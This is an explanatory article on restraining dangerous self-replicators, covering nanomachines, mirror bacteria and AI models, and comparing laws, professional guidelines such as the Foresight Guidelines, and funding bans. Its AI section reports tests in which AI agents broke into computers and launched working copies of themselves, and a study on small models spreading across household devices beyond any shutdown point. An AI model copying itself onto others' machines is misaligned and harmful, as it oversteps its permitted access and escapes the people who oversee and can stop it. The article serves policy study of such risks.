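# Norms and Prohibitions on Building Dangerous Self-Replicators

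## What a dangerous self-replicator is and how its construction could be restrained

A self-replicator is a system that makes working copies of itself, which can then make further copies. Bacteria and computer worms are both self-replicators. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and engineers have thought about building new kinds, including machines that assemble duplicates of themselves from raw material, bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, and AI programs that install themselves on other people's computers. Most replicators are harmless and many are useful, but a few of the proposed ones might spread through the open environment faster than anyone could remove them. A number of researchers have concluded that nobody should build these. They disagree about what kind of rule should stop people from building them, and about how much legitimate work the rule would prevent.

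### What counts as a replicator

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the basic logic of self-replication in the early years of the computer. A machine that reproduces needs a description of itself, which it must use twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as text to copy into the offspring, so that the offspring can reproduce too.

A dangerous self-replicator is a system that can copy itself in an open environment without human help and could do wide harm if it spread. A definition meant for safety has to mention the environment because whether something replicates depends on where it is. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) objects to the common idea that a true replicator must build itself entirely from scratch, since no known organism does. People need a mate and amino acids they cannot make, and a virus uses its host's whole metabolism,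 including the copying machinery.

*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) defines a narrower term, "autonomous replicator", as a device that carries both enough fabrication machinery to build another device like itself and the design instructions for doing so, along with the means to read them. One way to prevent autonomy is the "broadcast architecture", in which a machine carries no blueprint and builds only while an outside transmitter sends it encrypted orders. Autonomy in this sense is not the same as danger. Baker's yeast is autonomous, while a virus that can cause a pandemic is not, because it lacks the fabrication machinery.

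Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, use the other term, "inherently safe replicator", for a replicator that by design cannot survive mutation or evolve, and that neither consumes living things nor competes with them for resources. Besides broadcast control, they recommend a "vitamin architecture", in which the machine depends on an artificial substance that does not occur in nature, so a stray copy cannot get it and stops working. They think that enough such layers can make the chance of a malfunction as low as the designer likes.

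That may well be right about accidents, but it is less reassuring about people who want to remove the safeguards. Jacobstein concedes that a determined and sophisticated group could, "with considerable difficulty", engineer a controlled system into one that proliferates in the wild. So "inherently safe" describes a machine as its designer left it, and much of the later disagreement over bans is about how hard it would be for someone else to alter it.

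### Why yeast is not a menace

Freitas and Merkle also point out that civilization already depends on replicators. Yeasts and bacteria make beer, cheese and yogurt. Nearly all the rest of our food comes from crops and livestock, which reproduce. Engineered bacteria have produced human insulin since Eli Lilly introduced it in 1982, and a probiotic capsule on sale in 2003 held at least 2.9 billion live bacteria. Because of this long record, Freitas and Merkle expect that people will manage artificial replicators too.

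Each of these examples is harmless because it lacks at least one of three properties: it copies itself without help, it can live on what the open environment supplies, and nothing checks its spread. Modern wheat depends on people to sow and weed it. A laboratory strain that needs a nutrient supplied only in the lab will multiply in its flask but die outside. Wild yeast copies itself without help and finds its own sugar, but competitors, grazers and a limited supply of sugar check its spread.

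A replicator can pass these tests partly or fully. An invasive species that has left its predators behind partly passes the last one, and can do a lot of damage before something new limits its spread. Whether a spreading replicator does harm also depends on what it eats, infects or occupies. But a system that passes all three tests has nothing in its surroundings to stop it. The record that Freitas and Merkle cite is weak evidence about such a system, because it consists almost entirely of organisms that evolved among their natural enemies.

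### Three cases

**Self-replicating nanomachines.** The standard example is a factory smaller than a cell, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in a passage that Freitas and Merkle reprint. A molecular tape holds the instructions, a reader turns the tape's bumps into movements, and robot arms about a hundred atoms long assemble the copy piece by piece from ordinary chemicals. Drexler estimated that the parts would take under 150 million atoms and allowed a billion to leave a margin. People fear a version that could feed on whatever it found outdoors, including living matter, and turn it into more of itself, an outcome called "gray goo". A device in a bottle of prepared chemicals is no threat. Nobody has built either kind.

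**Mirror organisms.** Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life uses "right-handed" building blocks for DNA and RNA and "left-handed" ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. On its own, it would work just as well as the ordinary strain it mirrored. The danger is in how it would interact with other organisms, because living things recognize, digest and attack one another by fitting molecules together, and mirror molecules would be the wrong shape to fit.

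Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in effect applied the three tests to a mirror bacterium. Bacteria copy themselves without help. Many nutrients have no handedness, and *E. coli*, the common gut and laboratory bacterium, grows well on these alone, so its mirror version should too. They judge that natural environments and the bodies of possible hosts hold enough of these nutrients. The usual checks would mostly fail, because the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it, many predators might be unable to digest it, and immune systems might not properly recognize it. Single mirror molecules, such as proteins, do not pose the same danger because they do not multiply. Attendees at a US National Academies workshop likewise saw few risks in the molecules but possible danger in escaped mirror cells that can live on nutrients without handedness.

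Mirror organisms do not exist yet. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that the ability to create them is perhaps ten to thirty years away. People would have to make a mirror bacterium, because evolution moves in small steps and cannot flip every molecule in a cell to its mirror image at once.

**AI systems that copy themselves.** An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and ordinary software that runs them. To reproduce, it needs only another computer with enough memory and a way to gain access to it, not ore or nutrients. The historical study *From Idea to Reality* calls this logical self-reproduction and notes that it avoids the extra difficulties of physical self-reproduction. The open environment is the internet, the supplies are poorly secured computers, and the checks on its spread are passwords, software patches and administrators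 who notice unusual activity.

This case is the most immediate. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (May 2026) reported tests in which AI agents broke into machines and launched working copies of themselves there. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman, who work for the AI company Anthropic, judged that small models might be months away from spreading slowly across cheap devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, with no central point at which anyone could shut them off. Hintze notes that the largest models currently need so much computing power that covert copies would be easy to spot.

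The nanotechnologists' definition of an inherently safe replicator also fits AI systems poorly, because it was written for molecular machinery. A model that spreads by copying its weight file exactly does not evolve, and it does not consume living things, so a literal reading of the definition would class it as inherently safe. Yet Zhou and Freeman stress that such a program, unlike ordinary malware, could work out for itself how to use a device it had never encountered. It can therefore adapt without mutating, which the definition does not cover.

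### Why the debate is about construction

Suppose one replicator escapes, and it and its descendants double in number every hour with nothing to limit them. After *t* hours there are 2^*t* of them, which is 256 after eight hours and about 65,500 after sixteen. If each is the size of a bacterium, that is still a speck nobody would notice. After 24 hours there are 2^24, or about 16.8 million, half of which appeared in the last hour.

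If a clean-up crew arrives at hour twenty, when a replicator that doubles every hour has reached a little over a million copies, and destroys 99.9 percent of them at once, about 1,050 survive. Ten hours later there are more than a million again. Such a clean-up would be a great success against an ordinary spill, but it sets this replicator back only ten hours. Just to hold the number steady, the crew would have to destroy half of all the copies every hour, wherever they had spread.

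Replication is faster in Drexler's calculation. His nanomachine handles a million atoms a second, so it takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build a billion-atom copy. One machine working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If the copies also replicate, there would be over 68 billion machines by then, and in less than a day the total would weigh a ton.

Doubling stops when a replicator runs out of food, space or vulnerable computers. The doubling time determines how fast it approaches that limit, but the limit itself depends on what the open environment supplies. Doubling times also vary widely. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator on household devices to take days to double. At three days per doubling, the same 24 doublings would take 72 days, which is long enough to respond if a response is available.

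Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect particular people and places, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems before mirror bacteria had spread and diversified. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. No one has observed such an organism, and Adamala and colleagues call their own analysis "necessarily uncertain". Still, the doubling sum explains why the uncertainty makes them more cautious. Holding back would sacrifice some research if they are wrong, but ignoring them if they are right would leave no second chance to contain the bacteria.

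The nanotechnologists are more hopeful about defense. Freitas and Merkle expect that every protection people have developed against harmful organisms will have a mechanical counterpart at least as good, and Jacobstein discusses an artificial "immune system" of countermeasures. But Freitas and Merkle insist on advance planning, and Jacobstein wants the immune system in place before an attack.

### From Dyson's lecture to the mirror-life warning

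Novelists had been imagining runaway machines since the 1910s. Among scientists, Freitas and Merkle name the physicist Freeman Dyson as perhaps one of the earliest to raise the concern. In a 1970 lecture that they quote at length, Dyson imagined a rock-eating automaton that would cover deserts with solar generators. His scenario includes the first legal rule in this literature, a fairly relaxed license that eventually lets the automaton multiply if each machine remembers the original landscape and restores it should people abandon the site.

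Dyson (1972), in *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*, a lecture at Birkbeck College in London, was warier of self-reproducing machines. Such a machine would divide its labor as a cell does, with software in place of DNA and machine tools in place of protein. Dyson thought the technology could end material want if used wisely, but that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He guessed that people might strictly limit such machines on Earth, for aesthetic or ecological reasons, and send them to the moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could not harm the planet. He assumed that the machines' programs would "remain always under human control" and that the danger lay in human folly.

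Drexler dropped that assumption in 1986. In a passage that Robert Freitas quotes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he warned that such machines might prove "too tough, small, and rapidly spreading to stop" unless people prepared for them. The remark about preparation got less attention than the image of the biosphere reduced to dust. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, as *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported.

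In December 2024, Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, raised the concern again, this time in biology. Dyson and Drexler had speculated about machines that no laboratory knew how to begin building, whereas some of these scientists had long aimed to make mirror bacteria. Most were skeptical at first that there was much to fear, but the group concluded that nobody should make mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, without compelling evidence of safety. The favored safeguard, like the vitamin architecture, makes the bacterium depend on a molecule that nature does not supply. The group rejects this safeguard because evolution or human error could defeat it, and because further engineering could remove the dependence fairly easily once such a bacterium existed. Freitas and Merkle, by contrast, would permit a replicator with enough safeguards and want a legal ban only on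 the rest.

### Four instruments of restraint

There are four main instruments for preventing the construction of dangerous self-replicators. They differ in who makes them, whom they apply to, and what happens to a person who ignores them.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (law) | Legislatures and regulators; states, by treaty | Everyone in the jurisdiction, whoever pays for the work | Fines, prison, loss of a license; sanctions between states |
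| Professional guidelines | A field's own practitioners and institutes | Those whose funder, employer or insurer requires compliance | A contract, insurance terms or access to technology; otherwise nothing formal |
| Scientists' agreement | Researchers, in public | Those who sign, and informally those who want to work with them | Reputation, and the collaborators and posts that go with it |
| Funding ban | A public agency, foundation or company | Those who want that funder's money | The grant; the work itself stays legal |

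The main example of the professional kind is the Foresight Guidelines, which grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The closest example of an agreement among scientists is a statement that followed a meeting at Asilomar, also in California, in February 2025. According to a Think Global Health article by two people who helped write the mirror-life warning, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing the statement. It opposes mirror life "unless future research convincingly demonstrates" that the risks would not be severe. Any of the four kinds can be conditional in this way, and a pause that lasts until someone meets stated conditions is called a moratorium.

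In practice these instruments overlap. Adamala and colleagues ask funders to declare that they will not support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and in the same paragraph recommend that governments consider new laws. Guidelines in particular tend to rely on something else for enforcement. In 2000 James Von Ehr, the president of Zyvex, one of the first nanotechnology companies, wanted grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the Foresight Guidelines before funding advanced work. A researcher who refused would have broken no law but would have had to find funding elsewhere.

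## The case for a legal prohibition

Some people want a law mainly because a researcher who loses one funder can look for another. Guidelines, agreements and funding bans work on people who want something from the rule-maker, such as a grant, a job or a good reputation, but a legal prohibition also applies to people who want none of these.

### Why a pledge may not be enough

A laboratory that builds a dangerous self-replicator gets any benefit, perhaps a paper or a patent, while the whole world shares the danger. In 2016 Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who later co-wrote the mirror-life warning, asked whether researchers "really have the right to run an experiment" whose failure affects everyone, according to MIT Media Lab's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He was talking about gene drives, engineered genes that spread themselves through a wild population, which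 he had helped to invent.

Eight billion people cannot each consent to the risk of a dangerous self-replicator the way patients consent to a drug trial. The nearest substitute is a decision by a legislature that answers to at least some of them. Even a sincere agreement among scientists leaves the decision with the people who would otherwise do the work. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, warn that some scientists may have "vested interests in preserving their own lines of research", and want policymakers to hear from ethicists, industry and civil society groups as well.

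Under a liability rule, the law would let the laboratory go ahead but make it pay for any damage. This fails when the damage would exceed anything the laboratory or its insurer could pay, and a lawsuit cannot restore a destroyed ecosystem. Liability works fairly well for more limited harms, such as a factory's solvent spill.

A voluntary agreement is also more likely to fail when more laboratories have to comply. Suppose that fifty laboratories could build a dangerous replicator, and that each has a 1 percent chance of doing so over the next decade despite the agreement. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^50, or roughly 40 percent. If a law cut each laboratory's chance to 0.1 percent, the total would fall to about 5 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the laboratories act independently, which real ones do not. But the example shows how a compliance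 rate that would be very good for tax law could still end in disaster here. A laboratory could also break the agreement without malice. If all fifty estimate the risk honestly and each acts on its own estimate, the most optimistic one may build the replicator even if the others think it too dangerous.

The most practical argument for a law is that private money could fund the creation of mirror bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues expect mirror bacteria to take more than ten years, but think that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might bring them sooner. A large company or a very rich person could pay that. The synthetic biologist John Glass, who helped to build the first cell that ran on a laboratory-made genome, can imagine a drug company that promises to keep its mirror life contained. "Perfect biocontainment is a myth," he says in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Such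 a company needs no grant and may not care what other scientists think. Unlike a professional society, a state can search the company's premises, seize its equipment, jail its directors and force suppliers to report suspicious orders.

### Proposals for nanomachines

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas, then a research scientist at Zyvex, called for an immediate international moratorium on "all artificial life experiments implemented as nonbiological hardware". By artificial life he meant "autonomous foraging replicators", machines that copy themselves and find their own materials and energy. He named no condition for lifting the moratorium.

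Freitas exempted purely biological replicators because the safety guidelines of the US National Institutes of Health already covered them, and software simulations because he considered them essential preparation. A machine that builds only when it receives instructions from a transmitter would presumably be exempt too, since it is not autonomous.

Freitas proposes the moratorium at the end of a paper that is otherwise fairly reassuring. He calculated that the smallest machine able to feed on living matter might copy itself in about 100 seconds and could, in theory, consume the biosphere in about three hours. But replication at that speed would give off so much heat that monitors would detect it immediately. A population that grew slowly enough to add about 4°C to global warming would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere, which he thought was ample warning.

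One reason to forbid the experiments, even if the machines are easy to spot, is that the defenses did not exist. Freitas also recommended permanent infrared surveillance by satellite and a long research program on countermeasures, and a moratorium would have allowed time to develop both. Some attacks would also be harder to detect. Freitas considered machines that multiply quietly and start destroying things only once there are enough of them. He estimated that inspecting every cell on Earth apart from bacteria about once a year would take around 10^21 monitoring robots drawing about 10 gigawatts. Forgoing some experiments seems a small burden compared with monitoring on that scale.

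Freitas also thought that such a machine was highly unlikely to arise by accident alone. He thought it would take a long, deliberate effort or experiments in general-purpose artificial life, perhaps using genetic algorithms (programs that improve a design through mutation and selection). This strengthens the case for a law, because laws are much better at stopping deliberate projects than accidents.

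The exemption for biological replicators in Freitas's proposed moratorium is harder to defend now. The NIH guidelines bind institutions that take NIH money, and many others follow them by choice, but a privately funded company can ignore them. The exemption would also have covered mirror bacteria, which are purely biological replicators.

Four years later, Freitas and Merkle proposed a stronger rule: artificial physical replicators that are not inherently safe "should not be designed or constructed" and should be "legally prohibited", with national and international legal and economic sanctions. This standing ban depends on how safe the design is rather than on whether the machine forages. It covers designing as well as building, which fits poorly with the earlier exemption for simulations, since a sufficiently detailed simulation of a replicator is close to a blueprint.

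Freitas and Merkle saw law as compatible with self-regulation. Both had helped draft the Foresight Guidelines, which themselves recommend criminal prosecution for misuse where appropriate, while asking for "the minimum necessary legal environment".

American legislators never came close to banning self-replicators. In May 2003 the House of Representatives passed a nanotechnology bill that called for a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines, and their release into nature, needed standards or guidelines. Freitas and Merkle report that the final law dropped this study and called instead for one on whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible as a manufacturing method.

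### Calls for a law on mirror organisms

Glass has made the bluntest call for a ban, writing in the *Financial Times* that people should choose not to build mirror life and "pass laws to ensure nobody can", as quoted in Landymore's *No Mere Mirror*, an article for the news site Futurism. Glass's piece is probably *The race to stop mirror organisms*, which the newspaper published on 24 August 2025 and his institute, the J. Craig Venter Institute, lists on its web page *Risks of mirror bacteria*. His view carries some weight because he builds synthetic cells himself, and a badly drafted law could easily hinder his work.

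Cuéllar and colleagues published their commentary in October 2025 through the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank that takes no institutional positions. They want funders to commit now to not paying for the creation of mirror bacteria, but they do not ask for a criminal ban. An international code of conduct and voluntary commitments could then lead to government policies with clear red lines.

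Cuéllar and colleagues base their argument for starting early on nuclear history. Governments agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy in January 1946, five months after Hiroshima. By then, many countries did not want to give up the option of building a bomb. The treaties that followed limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not prevent it. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, and Cuéllar and colleagues know of nobody trying to make one and see little to gain from having one, so a government would give up very little by renouncing mirror bacteria now.

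The comparison is less encouraging about enforcement, because a uranium enrichment plant is large and hard to hide, while a laboratory making mirror molecules looks like any other laboratory. Cuéllar and colleagues also admit that nobody has settled where the red lines should go. They could be left unsettled for a while in a code of conduct, but not in a criminal law, because people have to know in advance what would send them to prison.

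*The Economist* joined the calls for a ban at the start of October 2026. According to RT en Español's *Vida espejo* (2026), a summary by the Russian state broadcaster, the magazine's editorial board argued that countries capable of the research should agree not to fund it and should ban it in the public and private sectors now, before viable synthetic cells exist. To catch secret projects, the magazine proposed better reporting of suspicious orders to biochemical suppliers, screening of orders for molecules of the opposite handedness, and barriers to stop public AI models from helping with mirror biochemistry.

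Despite these calls, no country seems to have outlawed making mirror organisms as of early December 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, but the committee's recommendations are not binding. In mid-November 2026, Glickstein and colleagues were still writing a basic guide for policymakers who might be new to the idea, and RAND's description of the guide referred to "emerging policy discussions".

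### What the Biological Weapons Convention covers

The Biological Weapons Convention already restricts dangerous microbes. It opened for signature in 1972, and nearly every country has joined. In Article I, each member promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also forbids weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes or in war.

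Whether a stock of anthrax violates Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention depends on how much there is and what it is for, because the article does not list banned organisms. The treaty therefore covers agents that had not been invented when it was drafted, and its members have confirmed at review conferences that artificial organisms count. This means the treaty already forbids making a mirror bacterium as a weapon.

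The Biological Weapons Convention probably does not forbid making mirror bacteria to manufacture drugs. Cuéllar and colleagues describe this as the clearest potential benefit of mirror bacteria, which could produce certain mirror molecules, although chemists can already make such molecules by conventional synthesis. Making drugs is a peaceful purpose, and Article I sets no limit on how dangerous a peaceful project may be. A lawyer could reply that a microbe capable of wrecking the biosphere is a *type* of agent that no peaceful purpose could justify, in any quantity. The treaty's members could adopt that reading at a review conference. Until they do, anyone who wants to use the treaty to stop a peaceful project has to establish first that this reading is correct.

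US criminal law illustrates the gap. Section 175 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify, but it counts "bona fide research" as a peaceful purpose.

The Convention also binds states, which have to pass their own laws to restrict individuals and companies, and it has no inspectors. Freitas's machines would probably fall outside it, because a foraging robot made of diamond is neither a biological agent nor a toxin.

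### What a statute would have to contain

To close the gap, a statute would have to forbid building a dangerous self-replicator regardless of the maker's purpose. Bans on human cloning are the nearest precedent. Britain's experience is more instructive than Alabama's 2026 cloning bill because a British court case has already tested how such laws define what they cover.

A 1990 British law required a license to create or use human embryos outside the body, and it defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Cloning replaces the nucleus of an egg and involves no fertilization. In November 2001 a High Court judge concluded that cloned embryos therefore fell outside the law, which left them unregulated. Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act in under three weeks. Higher courts later overruled the judge, but a country worried about a dangerous replicator would not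 want to wait for an appeal to settle whether its law applied.

The drafters of 1990 defined an embryo by the only way of making one that they had in mind, and biosafety rules could go wrong in a similar way. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that oversight based on particular organisms or genetic sequences fits synthetic cells badly, because they range from chemical assemblies that cannot replicate to entities with genomes. Neither kind of rule would easily cover a mirror bacterium. It would belong to no species on any list of dangerous pathogens, and its DNA could have the same sequence as that of a harmless laboratory strain, in mirror-image form.

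Tucholski would tie the rules to a system's properties, its intended use and where people deploy it. For a dangerous self-replicator, the property that matters is the ability to spread outdoors, which can be tested conclusively only by releasing one. A statute therefore needs to use a different property that a court can check before any release. For mirror life, it might prohibit any cell that can reproduce and whose proteins and genetic material are wholly or mainly of the opposite handedness to those of known life. Without "mainly", a builder could include one ordinary protein and claim that the ban didn't apply. For nanomachines, the term "autonomous foraging replicator" would be easier to apply than "inherently safe", which would require a judge to decide whether a machine could ever evolve.

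The next choice is which act to forbid. Britain's 2001 law made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman, but scientists could still create cloned embryos for research under license. A law against *releasing* replicators would similarly leave laboratory work legal, and the United States has tried one. According to the writer Press, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, the first patented genetically engineered microbe, which ate oil, led Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency to prohibit the use of engineered microbes outside sealed laboratories. The ban delayed the use of microbes to clean up oil for a few years, until scientists improved oil-eating strains without genetic engineering. After field tests in 1988, the agency reported that the method cost about a fifth as much as earlier ones.

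That was an acceptable sacrifice for the sake of caution, but a ban on release does little about a replicator that might escape by accident and then be impossible to recover. The law has to forbid making one. It also has to punish attempts and those who knowingly fund them, since otherwise the police could act only once the organism existed. How early in the research the offense should begin is a separate dispute.

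Criminal liability usually depends on what the defendant knew or intended. Nobody is going to make a mirror bacterium by accident, and Freitas thought much the same about biosphere-eating machines, so a statute could punish only people who know what they are making without leaving a serious loophole. Experiments that let machines evolve freely are an exception, because the experimenter may not know what they will produce. Recklessness, meaning consciously taking a serious risk, would be a better standard there. A sincere belief that the containment would hold should not be a defense, because it would excuse the drug company that Glass has in mind.

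Exemptions would protect most of the useful research. Mirror peptides, short chains of mirror-image protein building blocks, might make long-lasting drugs because the body does not readily break them down. "We see absolutely no reason to prohibit this," Glass says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. A ban could also exempt simulations, as Freitas did. An exemption for defense is riskier. The Biological Weapons Convention allows work for protective purposes, and vaccine researchers need small amounts of real pathogens. But if a ban on mirror bacteria copied that provision, any government could build the bacteria to learn how to fight them. Legislators would do better to leave out the defense exemption and repeal the ban if convincing evidence of safety appeared.

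Suitable penalties are hard to set. The British cloning law allowed up to ten years in prison, but no sentence is proportionate to a global catastrophe, and a longer one will not deter someone who is sure nothing will go wrong. The economic sanctions that Freitas and Merkle wanted might deter a company more effectively. If a firm could not patent or sell anything it made with a mirror organism, it would have little reason to build one. Courts would also need the power to halt a project early, and the reports from suppliers that *The Economist* proposed would help the authorities find it in time.

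Finally, the law has to reach other countries. Vaughn Cooper, who also co-wrote the mirror-life warning, asks in Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* how anyone can control research that "can take place in dozens of laboratories in many countries". Section 175 covers offenses that Americans commit abroad, and a replicator statute could do the same. This would stop an American company from flying its own scientists to a country without a ban, though it might still hire foreigners there. A treaty could go further by requiring every member to create the same offense and to prosecute or extradite suspects, as the treaty on aircraft hijacking does.

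Treaties take years, but a ban could be largely effective before every country had joined. As long as making a mirror bacterium requires hundreds of millions of dollars and rare skills, laws in the few countries that have both would cover most of the people able to do it. But that group may grow. The geneticist George Church, quoted in Noema, thinks that somebody "sufficiently mischievous" could already start from what scientists have published.

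## The case for professional guidelines

Legislators usually learn about a new hazard from the people who work on it. The engineers who first designed self-replicating nanomachines on paper also described how they might escape, and some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to make them. Supporters of professional guidelines think such people should write the first rules, because they can start years before legislators take an interest and they know which details of a design matter. Freitas and Merkle, for instance, listed 137 properties in which replicator designs can differ, such as the share of its own parts that a machine can make or repair. Jacobstein regards each property as a place where an engineer could add a control.

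A professional body can also revise its rules quickly, because it can change a definition as soon as its members agree on a better one. By contrast, the British law that defined an embryo by fertilization was in force for a decade before cloning exposed the gap, and only a court or Parliament could close it.

The third argument is that colleagues are more likely to notice unsafe work than inspectors, who may visit a laboratory only a few times a year. A colleague at the next bench sees the work every day and can tell when a machine is missing a safeguard. Jacobstein argues that professional ethics and shared norms help to ensure that people notice unsafe practices and act on them. This is plausible for an ordinary university department, but less so for a company where everyone nearby has a stake in the project.

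Jacobstein also appeals to nanotechnologists' self-interest, telling them that the controls outsiders impose on them will depend partly on how well their voluntary ones work.

### The Monterey rules

The Foresight Guidelines are the most detailed attempt to apply these ideas to self-replicators. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in Palo Alto, California, and its sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, brought twelve people to Monterey for a weekend in February 1999. The group included Drexler, Merkle, Jacobstein and the law professor Glenn Reynolds.

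The group discussed its draft at Foresight meetings during 1999, and Merkle attached a copy to testimony before Congress that June. The participants were still debating whether it was ready to publish widely when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned about self-replicating technologies in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. Foresight invited Joy to a workshop that May. Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, and Jacobstein worked the feedback into the version that Foresight published in June, sooner than a legislature could usually have acted.

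The central rule of the June 2000 version is that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The rule covers what a machine is capable of doing, so a developer cannot satisfy it by promising to keep the machine indoors. The version then lists design features that would make a machine comply.

One safeguard is the broadcast architecture, in which machines receive their copying instructions from a transmitter instead of storing them. A machine that drifts out of range stops copying, and operators can stop all the others by switching the transmitter off. Offspring inherit no blueprint, so an error in one machine's instructions does not pass to later generations. Because these protections depend on who controls the transmitter, the drafters wanted developers to encrypt the instructions to make them harder to steal.

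Another safeguard is the vitamin architecture, which the drafters extended to dependence on a single artificial fuel. Suppose a spill releases a thousand machines along with enough of the vitamin for a million copies. However fast the machines double, they can make no more than a million copies, because all their descendants draw on the same stock. The safeguard fails if the substance turns out to exist in nature or a machine changes so that it no longer needs the vitamin.

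Evolution would strongly favor a change of that kind, since a mutant that didn't need the vitamin could spread outdoors without competition from its relatives. The drafters discouraged evolution in manufacturing systems and added that if a machine carries its own blueprint, its designers should encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. In an ordinary digital file, one wrong character changes one instruction, and the altered machine may still work. If the encryption works as intended, one wrong character turns the decoded blueprint into nonsense, and the machine that inherits it cannot build anything. This leaves no slightly different working machines for natural selection to act on. A machine that copied itself perfectly could still spread, so encryption is useful mainly for preventing mutations that would remove the other safeguards.

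Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the Guidelines, according to Freitas and Merkle. He wondered whether living cells had evolved their own encryption against viruses, which hijack a cell's copying machinery.

Termination dates are simpler, but their effect depends on whether offspring inherit the parent's date. If a machine that doubles every hour has a fixed date ten hours away and passes that date to its offspring, the whole population stops at about a thousand. If each new machine instead gets its own ten hours, individual machines expire but the population keeps growing. The drafters wrote of "termination dates", which suggests the first arrangement, though they did not spell it out.

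The drafters also wanted control signals to run through the whole device so that its subassemblies would not work independently. A copying arm that broke off or was removed would then be useless. Audit trails record which machine made which, but do not physically stop anything. An operator can use them to notice when a machine is missing, and an investigator can use them to trace a stray one to its source.

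Together, these layers could provide a great deal of protection. If three safeguards each fail once in a thousand times, independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. But Drexler's machine could have 68 billion descendants in ten hours, and about 68 of them would have lost all three safeguards. Two more layers of the same quality would cut the expected number to less than one in ten thousand, which is roughly why Freitas and Merkle recommend using dozens. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, however, and a design mistake shared by every copy would break that assumption.

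To encourage compliance, the drafters proposed insurance discounts for developers who certified that they followed the rules. They also wanted to limit access to the most advanced technology to developers who agreed to the rules. Insurance is useful because an insurer with money at stake has a reason to check whether developers comply. Like liability, it works less well when the damage is too great for anyone to pay for.

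### From rules to scorecards

In October 2004 the Foresight Institute published a fourth version, which Jacobstein had rewritten as three scorecards. Companies were already using self-assessment in their quality programs, and he thought it would move people from loose recommendations toward checking their own conduct. The scorecards for professionals and companies had eight statements each, and the one for governments had eleven. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each statement, so the highest possible total was 40 for professionals and companies and 55 for governments.

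Some of the guidelines became stricter. In 2000 the drafters had "discouraged" evolution, while the 2004 scorecard for industry called for machines incapable of it. The new version also called for factories designed without self-replicating machines, on the ground that manufacturing did not need them. Developers were to avoid using replicators elsewhere "except in approved and controlled circumstances", but the new version did not specify who would give approval.

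The vitamin rule became broader and more precise. A self-replicating machine would have to depend on something available only where someone had deliberately supplied it, such as information, a material or an energy source. This is close to what a criminal statute would require. A regulator could seal a machine in a chamber with everything nature provides, withhold the special ingredient, and see whether the machine still made copies. This test would be much easier than proving the machine could never spread outdoors.

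The scoring was a step backward, however, because it turned the absolute rule of 2000 into one item in a total. Each statement counts for the same five points, so a company whose machine could replicate in the wild would lose no more points for that than for failing to distinguish self-replicating machines from other products. Foresight thought precise scoring was unnecessary at that stage, and the people giving the scores had the most reason to be generous. The government scorecard did make access for outside inspectors a condition of using advanced systems, which would have helped, but no government adopted it.

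In the sixth version, of April 2006, Jacobstein kept the scorecards but narrowed the focus to autonomous replicators. He accepted that replicators under outside control might be useful in medicine, environmental monitoring and security.

He also made a stronger claim for voluntary rules. The 2004 version said that soft law, meaning norms and guidelines without legal force, "may be, in some instances, as effective" as hard law. The 2006 version said that professional ethics, soft law and cultural norms were "at least as effective" in preventing unsafe practices. Both versions used the same main precedent, the NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, so it is hard to see what justified the change.

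The 2006 version also expressed the hope that the Guidelines would become specific enough to form the basis of "a legally enforceable framework", perhaps with random inspections and stiff penalties. There would be little point in such a framework if soft law worked at least as well as hard law. Jacobstein partly resolves this tension by calling soft law a "first line of defense". On that reading, guidelines help the many people who want to behave well, and legislators can learn from experience with them what to write into law for the rest. This claim is more modest and more convincing than the one about effectiveness.

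### What the Guidelines achieved

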